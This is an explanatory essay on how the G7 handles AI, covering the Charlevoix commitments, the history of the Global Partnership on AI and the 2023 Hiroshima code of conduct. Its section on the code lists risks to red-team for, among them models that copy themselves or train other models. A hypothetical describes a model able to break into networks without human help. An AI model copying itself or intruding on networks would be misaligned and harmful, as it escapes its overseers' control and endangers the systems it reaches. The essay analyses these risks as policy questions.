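# The G7 and advanced AI: what leaders' summits discuss, what they agree and what becomes of it

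## What the G7 is and how it produces a text on AI

The Group of Seven (G7) is an informal forum of seven rich democracies: the United States, Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom, France, Italy and Canada. The European Union also takes part. The leaders meet at an annual summit, and their ministers and officials hold dozens of smaller meetings in the months around it. The group began in 1975 by discussing oil prices and currencies, and has since added wars, epidemics, development aid and, from 2018, artificial intelligence (AI).

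The G7 economies produced about 45 percent of world output in 2025, according to figures in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the G7 Do?*. The companies with the most capable AI models are based in the United States, and the other six members depend heavily on what those companies sell. The leaders therefore have good reasons both to discuss AI and to disagree about it. Their agreements are not law, so how much a G7 text on AI matters depends on who agreed to it and how it is worded.

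### Members and presidency

Six countries attended the first summit, at Rambouillet near Paris, and Canada joined them a year later. The president of the European Commission, the EU's executive, has attended since 1977. The president of the European Council, who chairs the meetings of the EU's national leaders, has also attended since 2010, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *The G7*. Russia was a member from 1998 until 2014, when the others suspended it over Crimea.

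The presidency passes to a new country each January. Italy held it in 2024, Canada in 2025 and France in 2026, and the United States follows in 2027. The EU has a say in the texts but does not hold the presidency. The country holding the presidency hosts the summit, chooses the themes, pays for the meetings and decides which outsiders to invite. France invited Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea as partner countries for its summit at Evian in June 2026. Partners can support a text, but they are not members.

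The French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2026) says the group has "no legal existence, permanent secretariat or official members". It also has no charter and takes no votes, according to *The value of the G7* (2019) by Peter Boehm, a Canadian senator who was Canada's chief negotiator at several summits. The G7 therefore cannot pass a rule on AI, fine a company or send in an inspector. If the leaders promise a safety requirement, each of them must get it through a parliament or a regulator at home. Projects may also lapse from one summit to the next, because each new host decides which of them still deserve the leaders' attention.

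The G7 decides everything by consensus. Boehm thinks this gives its texts weight, because seven governments and the EU have all agreed to them. It also lets a single unwilling member spoil the others' work, and he cites the American refusals on climate change in 2017 and 2018 as examples.

### Why AI gets as far as the leaders

Three terms come up throughout the G7's work on AI. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run AI models. A country has AI sovereignty if it can obtain and use advanced AI and no other state or foreign company can cut off its access.

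Frontier-model risks, compute and sovereignty all raise problems too big for a digital minister. The risks go to leaders because the misuse that governments fear most, such as cyberattacks or help with biological weapons, is a matter of national security. Compute does because a large data centre needs power stations, grid connections and imported chips, which fall under several ministries. Sovereignty does because the country that can cut off supply may well be another G7 member, and then one head of government has to raise the matter with another.

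### From a priority to a leaders' text

The presidency passes its themes down to officials, who send text back up. *Présidence française du G7* (2026), a handbook by the French United Nations association (AFNU), describes three levels. The lowest consists of some 60 working groups of senior officials. The next consists of ministerial tracks, each of which brings together the ministers for one field. France kept these to seven in 2026 (finance, trade, foreign affairs, development, home affairs, digital and environment), while some earlier hosts ran as many as twenty. The highest level is the summit, which the leaders' personal representatives, called sherpas, prepare.

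Several G7 tracks deal with AI. The digital ministers do most of the work, but the French Treasury put competition in the AI sector on the finance ministers' agenda in *France's G7 Presidency in 2026*. A separate cyber group also looked at AI.

The G7's 2026 work on children and AI chatbots shows how the group produces a text. *Présidence française du G7 filière numérique* (2026), a press file from the French economy ministry's business department, the Direction générale des Entreprises, gives the dates. French ministers presented the digital track's four priorities, including the protection of minors online, on 3 February. Officials from the members' digital ministries then held four working meetings between 24 February and 27 May, with online sessions in between. The ministers met in Paris on 29 May. Their timetable set aside ten minutes for adopting the declaration, which suggests that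 they had little drafting left to do. By adopting it, they backed a G7 Common Set of Principles on a safer digital space for minors.

Less than three weeks later, at Evian, G7 leaders issued a call on the same subject. They welcomed their ministers' principles, asked companies to give conversational AI tools protective default settings for children, and told the ministers to assess progress by the end of the year.

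France originally sought age checks that would not let users simply type in an age. The leaders instead called for "effective and innovative age assurance mechanisms", in line with each country's circumstances and laws, and did not mention self-declaration. Qualifiers such as the one about national circumstances and laws let a government sign without changing anything at home.

The sherpas handle the last stage of the negotiations, which can be difficult. At the Charlevoix summit in 2018, Boehm and the other sherpas negotiated through the night to save the communiqué, the long text on all subjects that traditionally ends a summit. The Canadians had a chair's statement ready in case the talks failed. They had also negotiated seven shorter texts in advance, including one on AI, so that Canada's own projects would survive if the communiqué fell through.

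Short statements have since replaced the long communiqué. Philippe Etienne, the French sherpa from 2017 to 2019, recalled President Emmanuel Macron telling him before the 2019 summit that he did not want to spend his time "negotiating long conclusions". In 2025 the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, asked for a series of brief statements because a dispute over Ukraine could have prevented agreement on a single long one, The Logic reported in *Trump-less G7 summit produces consensus on AI, quantum and critical minerals*. The 2026 summit also ended without a communiqué. A long communiqué usually had room for a paragraph on a subject that nobody was ready to fight over, but now AI has to be covered in its own statement or in one on another subject.

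### Who stands behind which text

A leaders' statement is a text that all G7 leaders have agreed. It commits every member politically but not legally. Its title matters little. The leaders' nine texts from Evian, listed in the French Foreign Ministry's *La présidence française du G7 2026*, are called "statement", "declaration" or "call" with no visible difference in rank. A leader may still turn against a text after agreeing to it, as President Donald Trump did on Twitter after the Charlevoix communiqué was published.

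The commitments in a ministerial declaration come from the ministers of one track, who speak for their governments only within their own field. The American delegate on 29 May was Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and a promise from him does not bind the departments that run export controls or defence. Leaders can give a ministerial text more weight by taking it up in their own, as they did with the principles on minors.

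A chair's statement comes from the presidency alone and does not commit the other members to its wording, so it can cover subjects on which they failed to reach consensus. The 2025 summit at Kananaskis, in Canada, produced no joint statement on Ukraine, so Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, covered the war in the G7's *Chair's Summary* (2025). The distinction between a chair's text and an agreed one is not always clear. In *The Significant Performance of the G7's 2025 Kananaskis Summit*, John Kirton (2025) counted seven communiqués and a chair's summary, "with text agreed by all members". If that phrase applies to the summary too, the other members had agreed to Carney's wording, but he still issued it as the chair's text.

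The host's remarks to the press carry the least weight. At the close of the Evian summit, Macron (2026), in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*, listed the nine unanimous texts, none of which is about frontier models. He then told reporters that the leaders had also agreed to build a platform for cooperation on such models. His account of the conversation may be accurate. It commits France, but it commits the other governments only as far as they confirm it.

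### What the verbs promise

Within a single text the sentences differ just as much in force, and the verb is the first thing to look at. Take three invented examples:

- "We commit to test every frontier model before our governments buy it, starting on 1 July."
- "We ask our ministers to propose a common test for frontier models by 1 July."
- "We encourage developers to test frontier models before release."

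In the first, the leaders commit their own governments to do something by a set date, so anyone can check on 2 July whether they have done it. In the second, they firmly instruct ministers to produce a proposal, which the ministers can deliver on time even if no model is ever tested. In the third, the leaders promise nothing and only say what they would like others to do, so a developer who ignores it has broken no agreement.

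In real texts, the strength of a commitment is harder to judge. At Evian the leaders wrote that they "are committed to fostering a research and scientific ecosystem" on children and digital services. The verb expresses a commitment, but the sentence gives no date, no sum of money and no way to tell when it has been met. In their Paris declaration, the digital ministers of the G7 (2026) wrote "we will initiate discussions" on making AI risk assessments comparable, which is a real promise, but only to hold talks. They used weaker wording on an overview of ways to save resources in the digital sector, where "we note the French Presidency's efforts" only acknowledges that the work exists. France had wanted much more on this point, and Agence Europe, in *G7 agrees to protect minors online*, attributed the weaker result on data centres to American reservations.

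The G7 Research Group, which checks whether members keep their commitments, counts a sentence as a commitment only if it is a "discrete, specific, publicly expressed, collectively agreed statement of intent" (*Background on Compliance Assessments*). The third invented sentence above would clearly be hard to classify as one.

### The official outsiders

Engagement groups are official bodies through which parts of society address the G7 governments. There were 13 in 2026. Business 7 (B7) represents companies, Civil 7 (C7) represents charities and campaigning organisations, and Think Tank 7 (T7) brings together policy researchers. Others represent trade unions, women, young people, scientists, cities and the technology industry (Tech 7).

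The groups work mostly through written recommendations, which each group agrees among its own members and submits to the presidency. In an interview with Van Dusen (2025) in *Policy Q&A*, Boehm described the groups meeting before the summit and giving their input to the host's sherpa and her team. The recommendations cover a wide range of subjects. *Coopérer dans un monde fragmenté* (2026), from the think tanks of the T7, asks the big economies to coordinate their industrial policies, starting with critical minerals. The technology associations' joint declaration (Tech7, 2026) opens with the resilience, security and openness of digital systems.

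None of these groups has a seat in the negotiations, and sherpas do not have to take up their recommendations or explain why they didn't. B7 and Tech 7 held events in Paris on 28 May 2026, the day after the officials' last working meeting and the day before the ministers adopted their text, so new ideas raised there had little chance of getting in. The ministers thanked both groups by name in the declaration, along with T7 and the youth and labour groups, but readers cannot tell from this whose ideas, if any, made it into the text.

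### The G20, the OECD and the AI summits

The G7 governments also discuss AI in the G20, a larger group made up of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. It includes China, India, Brazil and Russia, and its member countries account for about 85 percent of the world economy. Its leaders first met in 2008, during the financial crisis. Like the G7, it has a rotating presidency, which the United States held in 2026. The seven like-minded governments of the G7 can agree on more than the G20 can, but they cannot commit China, the only large producer of advanced AI besides the United States.

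Unlike the G7, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a founding treaty and a permanent staff, based in Paris. It also has more members. The G7 has no staff of its own, so it relies on the OECD's. OECD officials supported the reporting framework in which companies describe how they manage AI risks, and they worked with the 2026 digital track on a tool that helps small firms judge whether they are ready to use AI. They can continue a project after a presidency ends, as long as governments still want it.

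The global AI summits are separate from the G7, and each has its own host and guest list. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and invited companies and international organisations as well as governments. Seoul followed in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and Delhi in February 2026. All G7 members signed the Seoul declarations, which led to a network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models. According to the Direction générale des Entreprises, governments could agree on safety in 2023 and 2024, but their talks have since turned more towards innovation. The two series influence each other. In May 2026 the G7's digital ministers promised talks on comparing risk assessments, and members of that same network were among those they wanted to take part. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

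## The 2018 Charlevoix statement and the Global Partnership on AI

The G7's interest in AI dates back to a Japanese proposal in 2016. The first institution to come out of its work on AI was the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), a body of governments and experts that started in June 2020 with 15 members. Canada and France came up with the idea around the time of the 2018 Charlevoix summit, and the United States opposed it for nearly two years. By 2024 GPAI had 29 members but no secure institutional base, and it merged with the OECD's AI programme.

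### Japan's eight principles

In April 2016 Japan's communications minister, Sanae Takaichi, hosted the G7's information technology ministers at Takamatsu, their first meeting in 21 years. She gave them a one-page document from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*, which listed eight principles for AI developers. Developers were to make their systems transparent, secure, safe and controllable by humans, protect privacy, respect human dignity, help users make choices, and answer for the results. Tsuchiya (2018), an official at the ministry, described the idea in *Towards AI Network Society* as a "non-regulatory and non-binding international framework" and recorded that the other countries agreed to it.

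The ministers agreed to rather little. Takaichi had general support for further discussion, according to *Japan pushes basic AI rules* (The Japan Times, 2016). The main text of the ministers' declaration mentioned AI once, in a list of emerging technologies with 5G and robotics, and left out the eight principles (G7 ministers, 2016). The British, EU, Italian, American and German delegates spoke after Takaichi at the closing press conference, and none mentioned AI, according to the transcript in *G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa Joint Press Conference* (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2016).

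Takaichi also told the press that the G7 should develop the principles with the OECD and other international organisations. This proposal mattered more than the declaration. Her ministry's advisers published a fuller draft of the principles in July 2017. That September, the G7 ministers met in Turin, where they endorsed "human-centric" AI and looked forward to more cooperation with OECD support. A month later, the ministry and the OECD held a conference on AI policy in Paris.

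The OECD's digital policy committee agreed in May 2018 to form an expert group. More than 50 people from governments, companies, unions, universities and campaigning organisations took part, and the group met four times. OECD governments adopted the result in May 2019 as the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, usually known as the OECD AI Principles. It was the first standard on AI agreed between governments, though it isn't legally binding. It contains five principles for trustworthy AI and five recommendations for national policy. In June 2019 the G20's leaders, including China's, welcomed principles drawn from it.

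Most of Japan's list reappears in the OECD text, including transparency, privacy, safety, security and accountability. The text has no separate principle on helping users, and it had no provision on overriding or shutting down a system that risks causing harm until governments added one in a 2024 revision.

Accounts differ on how much credit the G7 deserves. Andrew Wyckoff, then the OECD's director for science and technology, put Takamatsu under the heading "How it began" in his slides. His *Approaches to AI Regulation and Global Governance* (2023) also mentions an annex on research guidelines that helped to fund the OECD's work. His colleague Jerry Sheehan told the magazine Japan SPOTLIGHT that the work started "with a good push from Japan". But in its background note to the principles, the OECD traces its AI work to a technology forum it held in 2016 and doesn't mention Takamatsu. It seems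 that Japan supplied the idea and an early draft, and that the OECD's experts wrote the principles.

### What the leaders promised at Charlevoix

G7 leaders made their first commitments on AI at Charlevoix in June 2018. The *Charlevoix Common Vision for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), one of the short texts that Canada had negotiated in advance, has twelve numbered commitments. The leaders promised to promote "human-centric AI" and its commercial adoption, and to invest in research that earns public trust. They also promised to retrain workers, help small firms use AI, involve women and underrepresented groups in developing it, and ensure that it respects privacy rules.

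In *G7 AI Governance*, Kirton (2025) splits the twelve items into separate promises and counts 24, including one from elsewhere in the summit's texts. He classes 21 of them as dealing with risks, mostly privacy breaches, bias, weak security and lost jobs. The promises hardly address the national-security dangers of today's frontier models.

The leaders made weak commitments to "endeavour to promote", "encourage", "facilitate" and "support", with no dates or money attached. The last item is the most pointed. It backs action against forced technology transfer, unjustified rules on storing data locally and demands to disclose source code, all of which companies that sell software abroad had long complained about. The leaders also encouraged voluntary codes of conduct on digital security, including ones led by industry. Five years later the G7 wrote a broader code of its own, the Hiroshima code.

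Kirton writes that President Trump was "fully on board" with the Common Vision. His support is understandable, since the document called for no new regulation by his government. It also set up no institution.

### A climate panel for AI

The plan for an institution came from a separate text, the *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (Government of Canada, 2018), issued on 7 June 2018, two days before the Common Vision. The two countries called for an "international study group" of government experts and outside specialists from science, industry and civil society. Its members "must be able to work independently", with a small permanent structure to support them. The other five G7 countries did not sign, and Canada and France promised only to share the results of their preparatory work within the G7.

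By December the study group had become the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. Under the mandate that Canada and France presented to a G7 conference that month, the panel would "guide AI policy development" by producing reports at its members' request. WIRED's *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* (January 2020) reported that the two countries modelled it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body whose assessments helped governments agree on the facts of global warming.

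In May 2019, the Government of Canada published further details of the panel in *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019). The panel would have a steering committee, a secretariat, working groups and a yearly meeting of experts. Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, the EU, India and New Zealand had expressed interest, but the United States had not. Canada and France planned to launch the panel at the Biarritz summit that August.

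They missed that date. The Biarritz leaders acknowledged the project, according to Wyckoff, but committed only to "continue to explore ways" of sharing AI research and bringing international initiatives together. The G7 Research Group's *2019 G7 Biarritz Summit Final Compliance Report* (2020) contains this wording, and the second half of the commitment follows the panel's proposed mandate almost word for word. Canada and France had got their description of the panel's work into a leaders' text, but had not secured a commitment to the panel itself.

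### The American objections and the compromise

Lynne Parker, the US deputy chief technology officer, gave WIRED two reasons for staying out. She feared the group "could be too heavy-handed" and hold back the development of AI. She also thought it would duplicate the OECD, which already had a network of AI experts and a set of principles that the United States had endorsed.

The first objection looks exaggerated, because the panel could not have bound a government or regulated a company. It makes more sense if the Americans took the comparison with the climate panel seriously, since the IPCC's reports influence what governments regulate even though it has no legal powers. Cédric O, the French digital minister, replied that countries which did not want Chinese-style surveillance needed common rules. In December 2019 he raised the matter in Washington with Michael Kratsios, then the White House's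 chief technology officer and later the American delegate at the 2026 digital ministers' meeting.

Canada and France conceded most of what the Americans wanted. Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024) says the panel became a "partnership" because the Trump administration wanted no association with the IPCC. The new name was in use by January 2020, months before the United States joined, so it was probably a concession to bring the Americans in. The OECD would host the secretariat, and the partnership would be based on the OECD's AI Principles. Kratsios told the Associated Press that the American side had worked hard to make clear that the partnership would not be "a standard-setting or policy-making body" (published by Inquirer Technology as *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China*, 2020).

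By then, China had given the Americans a reason of their own to join. *Artificial Intelligence Can Serve Democracy* (2020), a White House opinion article published on 27 May, accused the Chinese Communist Party of using AI to punish critics of its response to the pandemic, and presented the partnership as a joint answer by democracies. Brookings adds that Washington wanted to influence the new body from inside. The narrower mandate also meant that joining required very little of the Americans.

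The United States, the last G7 government to support the partnership, held the G7 presidency in 2020 when the technology ministers agreed on 28 May to launch it. The partnership formally began on 15 June. GPAI's *Joint Statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) lists the G7 countries, the EU, Australia, India, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia and South Korea.

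### Experts, centres and money

The partnership's task was to carry out research and pilot projects that would "bridge the gap between theory and practice" in AI policy, as the OECD (2020) announced at the launch. Experts from universities, companies, governments and civil society worked in four groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. Two centres organised the groups, CEIMIA in Montreal and the French computing research institute Inria in Paris. Japan later added a third at NICT, its communications research institute in Tokyo. Each host country paid for its own centre.

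This arrangement made the partnership hard to fund. Brookings points out that one government can rarely give money to another's research centre, so the other members had little way of paying for the working groups. Canada and France had also attracted members by suggesting that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind. The need to pay for a secretariat became clear only gradually, and staff came and went.

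By 2024 each member's contribution to the secretariat was €54,000 a year, according to GPAI (2024), which set out the partnership's merger with the OECD. If all 29 members had paid in full, the secretariat would have received about €1.6 million a year. Brookings estimates that a new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. The figures are not quite comparable, since the centres' budgets came on top of the secretariat's, but nobody had guaranteed the partnership any funding for five years.

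Brookings describes "a dearth of useful outputs" from the partnership and compares it unfavorably with the OECD. In the same period, the OECD's expert network helped produce a definition of AI, a scheme for classifying AI systems that others used to manage risk, work on tracking AI incidents, and a collection of tools for problems such as biased training data. Regulators and companies could use these directly. G7 leaders continued to mention the partnership. At Cornwall in 2021 they looked forward to its Paris summit, and at Hiroshima in 2023 they told their ministers to work with it and the OECD on generative AI.

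### The merger of 2024

The agreement under which the OECD hosted the secretariat was due to end in December 2023. Members failed to negotiate a new one that year, so they extended the old one by six months. Eighteen of them formed a working group, which met five times and proposed two options. The partnership could keep its structure and find a secretariat outside the OECD, or it could combine with the OECD's AI work and keep its name. Members chose the second option in March 2024. Their ministers had until 28 June, two days before the extension ran out, to object to the final terms.

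The merger, which the OECD (2024) announced in New Delhi in early July, brought together 44 countries, six of them outside the OECD. All have equal rights and decide by consensus in a plenary that meets at least twice a year. Most of the partnership's money comes from the OECD's core budget. Under the merger paper's proposal, countries that do not pay into that budget would pay €20,000 a year, well under half the old contribution.

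The merged body is more secure, but its experts have less freedom than before. The three centres still take part in the discussions but have no vote, and a report can carry the GPAI name only if the governments in the plenary approve it. Experts who want to work on something outside the agreed programme must use a related brand, find their own funding and give governments three weeks to comment. In 2018 Canada and France had wanted a group that could work independently.

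### Why it stayed small

Brookings considers the partnership's confused mission its most basic problem. Many experts joined expecting to advise on policy, as the climate scientists do. Governments told them that policy belonged to official bodies such as the OECD and the European Commission, and that the experts' job was to supply practical tools. The United States insisted on this, but so did some large European countries, so American reluctance is only part of the explanation.

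The partnership was short of money partly because its mandate was weak, and its other weaknesses made the shortage worse. The OECD had set up its network of AI experts in February 2020, four months before the partnership began, so Parker's complaint about duplication had some merit. Experts who wanted to see results had a good reason to choose the OECD. According to Brookings, members outside Canada and France felt that the two founders controlled the work. A finance ministry would also have found it hard to justify spending millions on a body that could not make policy and did much the same work as another it already funded.

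The partnership's defenders point to its membership, which nearly doubled in four years and came to include Argentina, Brazil and Senegal. Brookings calls this an "impressive diplomatic achievement", and an essay published by CIRSD, a foreign policy think tank, suggests that no other international AI organisation may have had stronger support from states. Joining required very little of a government, so the size of the membership is weak evidence of influence. One lasting effect of the broad membership is that India, Brazil and the other non-OECD members now have an equal say in a forum where the OECD does its AI work, which they would probably not have obtained by applying individually.

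At Evian in June 2026, Macron cited the partnership as "an initial structure hosted at the OECD" and said that governments must now go further. He wanted democracies to use the platform he announced there to set common standards for frontier models. The United States had ruled out standard-setting in 2020 as a condition of joining the partnership. Canada and France accepted that condition because the partnership would otherwise have lacked the country with the most important AI companies. Any successor would need the United States just as much, and would also be asking it to agree to common standards.

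## The Hiroshima code of conduct of 2023

In 2023 the G7 governments wrote a voluntary code of conduct for developers of the most advanced AI systems. The Hiroshima code has eleven actions, including testing models before release, guarding them against theft and reporting publicly on what they can do. The governments finished it in a little over five months. The United States wanted the code, whereas the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) had waited two years for American consent. The governments finished quickly by leaving much of the substance to the developers, who decide for themselves which of their models the code covers, how much risk is acceptable and whom to tell about a danger.

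### From a paragraph to a code

The G7 leaders met at Hiroshima in May 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Their communiqué had a short passage on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The leaders told ministers to set up a working group to discuss the technology by the end of the year, with help from the OECD and GPAI. They suggested topics such as governance, copyright and transparency, but did not ask for a code of conduct.

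Yoichi Iida, an official at Japan's communications ministry, led the working group, according to the think tank CSIS's *In Conversation with Yoichi Iida* (2024). OECD staff first compiled a report on members' concerns about transparency, disinformation, intellectual property, privacy, fairness, security and safety. The G7's digital ministers (2023) welcomed the report at an online meeting on 7 September. They also published ten possible principles for developers, each a line or two long, and promised to develop a code.

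On 13 October the ministers released a fuller draft for consultation, with an eleventh principle, on data. The European Commission gave the public one week to answer a survey about it. One question was how to monitor whether companies followed the principles, with four possible answers: an internationally trusted organisation, national organisations, self-assessment or no monitoring. The accounting and consulting firm EY (2023) wanted self-assessment combined with outside checks, and independent verification in some of the riskiest cases. Davies, in *Response to EC Consultation on Draft G7 Guiding Principles*, proposed an extra principle on involving affected communities in the oversight of AI, but the G7 did not add it.

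Companies also had other ways to give their views. Iida moderated a session on generative AI in Kyoto on 8 October, and Digital Watch's *Multi-stakeholder Discussion on issues about Generative AI* (2023) lists speakers from Microsoft and Meta. Table.Media's *G7 agree on code of conduct for AI* (2023), citing government sources, reports that the members settled the code while Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, was visiting Washington and New York.

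On 30 October the leaders published a short set of guiding principles and a longer code, both with the same eleven headings. In the G7's *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), they "welcome" both and call on developers to commit to the code. They use their firmest verb, "instruct", for their own ministers, who had until the end of the year to complete a wider framework.

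The ministers endorsed that framework on 1 December. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025) lists its four parts as the OECD's report, the guiding principles, the code and a set of joint projects. By then the ministers had extended the principles to everyone who deploys or uses AI, but the code still applies only to developers. A Japanese ministry official later recalled the negotiations as brief, according to a University of Tokyo event record (2026).

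### What Japan, the EU and the United States wanted

Japan had wanted something like the Hiroshima code since its Takamatsu proposal of 2016. David Boling, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told GZERO Media that Japan hoped to influence how other countries regulate AI, but would "nudge countries, not judge countries".

The European Union was negotiating a binding law, the AI Act, and the European Commission's survey form stated that the G7 principles would not affect the law or the negotiations over it. Věra Jourová, a senior member of the Commission, described the code as a bridge until regulation was in place, Reuters reported (Foo, 2023). The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, urged developers to sign and implement the code as soon as possible (European Commission, *Commission welcomes G7 leaders' agreement on Guiding Principles*, 2023).

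The Biden administration already had its own text, a set of eight voluntary commitments that several leading AI companies had made in July 2023, published as the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In it, the administration promised to work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct". A G7 code that resembled these commitments would require little more of the companies and might spare them conflicting demands abroad. Inflection AI, one of the developers, supported the code for roughly this reason. Its *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* praises the code for building on the White House commitments and applying them globally.

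The drafters evidently worked from the American document. Both texts list cyber capabilities as a risk and add, in nearly the same words, that these could also be useful for defence. The passages on staff who might steal a model are almost identical. The G7 added nuclear risks, models that train other models, threats to democratic values, and chain reactions that could affect an entire city. The code also uses "placement on the market", a phrase from European product law, several times, so EU officials probably helped write it too.

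### What changed after the consultation

The drafters weakened several passages in October. The last principle in the G7's *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems* called for "data input controls and audits", and developers "should commit" to safeguards on personal data and copyrighted material. The final texts omit the audits, and the code only encourages the safeguards. Developers now have to mark AI-generated content only "where technically feasible". Under the draft, they were also not to build systems that "enable criminal misuse". The code replaces "enable" with "promote", which is much narrower because hardly any developer intends to promote crime.

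An American software industry association, SIIA (2023), had asked for changes in the same direction. It argued that a developer cannot rule out every misuse of a tool, that marking did not yet work reliably on text, and that courts were still deciding what companies may do with copyrighted works. But it sent these comments to the US government on 24 October, six days before the code was published, so they may have come too late to matter much. SIIA had also asked the G7 to limit the code to models more powerful than any then in use, but the drafters chose the broader phrase "the most advanced AI systems".

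The code includes details that the October draft lacked, such as a list of risks to test for and suggested contents for public reports.

### The eleven actions

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* covers the most advanced systems at every stage from design to use. It does not define "advanced", whether by computing power, ability or number of users, although EY and SIIA had both asked for a definition. Most of its instructions use "should" or "encouraged". A few begin "Organizations commit", which is odd because no organisation had signed the text. The phrase is probably left over from the White House commitments.

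The action on testing is the longest. A developer should have the model tested by its own staff and by independent outsiders, at several points and above all before release. One method is red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model cause harm. They should pay attention to seven kinds of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- offensive cyber capabilities
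- health and safety, including control of physical systems and critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- bias, discrimination and breaches of law
- threats to democratic values and human rights
- chain reactions with wide effects

The developer should then reduce the risks it finds and keep records. The stated aim is that systems "do not pose unreasonable risks", but the code sets no test for what is unreasonable. It also does not define who counts as independent, so a developer could hire a consultant for a few days and call that external testing.

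After release, the developer should watch for and act on new weaknesses, incidents and misuse. The G7 suggests paying outsiders who report flaws. The code does not define an incident or set a deadline for dealing with one. It also has no guidance for a developer that lets anyone download a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Once others have copied the weights, the developer can no longer monitor every use or withdraw the model.

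Under the code, developers should publish a transparency report with each "new significant" release. The report should describe the safety tests, the model's limits, its likely effects on society and the results of red-teaming. Developers decide which releases are significant. The list of contents also begins with "for example", so a report that covers few of these items could arguably comply.

Under the code, companies should share evaluation reports and information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards with each other, governments and researchers. They should also inform "relevant public authorities, as appropriate", while protecting intellectual property. EY had warned that businesses are reluctant to share their weaknesses widely and suggested confidential reports to a trusted expert body. The G7 neither created such a body nor chose an existing one.

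A developer also needs written risk management policies, which it should publish, keep up to date and teach to its staff. SIIA wanted the G7 to refer to the risk framework of NIST, the American standards institute, and EY wanted criteria for sorting systems by risk. The code includes neither, so two companies can both follow a "risk-based approach" and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

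The code's instructions on security are more concrete. A developer should store model weights in a secure environment, limit who can access them, fix vulnerabilities and run a programme to detect insiders who might steal the weights. But the code doesn't define levels of protection. Measures that stop a dishonest employee may not stop a foreign intelligence service, yet a developer could call its security "robust" in either case.

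Content marking means adding a watermark or other information about origin so that people can recognise a model's output. The mark should identify the model or service but need not identify the user. Developers should also try to offer a tool for checking whether content came from their system. The code does not specify how hard the mark should be to remove. It also does not limit marking to images and sound, where the techniques worked best in 2023. A developer of a text model could therefore decide that marking is not yet feasible and do nothing.

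Three of the actions are so broad that a company would struggle to break them. Two are to prioritise research on reducing risks and to prioritise AI for problems such as climate change, health and education. The code sets no share of budget or computing power for either. The third is to help develop international technical standards and use them "where appropriate", but the G7 does not name any. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, came out only in December 2023.

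Under the code, developers should manage the quality of their training data, reduce harmful bias and keep systems from revealing confidential information. The code encourages them to respect privacy and copyright, and tells them to comply with the applicable law. It does not settle whether they need permission to train on copyrighted work.

### A dangerous capability found before release

Suppose a company tests a new model two weeks before its planned release and finds that the model can discover unknown flaws in widely used software and break into a company network without human help.

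If the company follows the code, it records the finding and takes "appropriate mitigation" measures, which might include training the model to refuse such requests or restricting who can use it. It also keeps the model's weights secure. It should share what it learned about the capability with other developers and public authorities, as appropriate. If it releases the model, it should publish a report on the tests. The White House commitments had excused companies from publishing details that would be irresponsible to disclose. The G7 left out that exception, but the code's loose wording on reports gives the company much the same freedom.

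The company may hold the model back, offer it to a few security firms or release it to everyone. The code also allows the company to keep the capability, which "might be appropriate to include in a system" because defenders can use it too. The code comes closest to a ban in a sentence against developing or deploying systems in ways that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". The company can argue that its safeguards have made the risk less than substantial, and the code gives nobody the power to overrule it.

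The developer could also cancel the release and use the model internally. It would then not have to publish a transparency report, because the code requires those only for releases, even though someone could still steal the model or an employee could misuse it. The code also doesn't tell developers to warn the makers of other software when a model finds flaws in it. Its passages on reporting vulnerabilities cover only flaws in AI systems themselves.

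The code omits several things that a binding rule would normally settle. It sets no threshold of AI ability above which a company must stop. It specifies no authority to notify and no deadline, so the company might tell its own government's cyber agency, all the G7 governments or none. A company that ignores the code risks some embarrassment but no sanction, unless a national law imposes one.

### For and against a voluntary code

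The G7 went from its first paragraph to a finished code between May and October 2023. By comparison, the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the final text appeared in the EU's official journal only in July 2024. This comparison favours the G7, because binding laws take longer to write for good reasons. Still, powerful models were already on sale in 2023, and a company that wanted guidance could use the code at once.

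The best argument for making the Hiroshima code voluntary is probably that it allowed the United States to take part. Binding rules would have needed legislation from Congress, which had passed no general AI law, but the administration could agree to a voluntary code without Congress. A code without the United States would not have covered most of the companies it was meant for.

Supporters also value the code as a shared vocabulary. *Diverging paths to AI governance* (Callegari and Alaamer, 2025), a World Economic Forum article, presents the Hiroshima process as common ground between countries with very different approaches. Habuka and Socol de la Osa compared the G7 members' own AI rules with the code and found them highly compatible. A company could in principle document its red-teaming once and use the record in several countries. But Habuka and Socol de la Osa also recommend that the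 G7 develop a common AI vocabulary, which suggests that the members agree more on which topics to cover than on how to define the terms.

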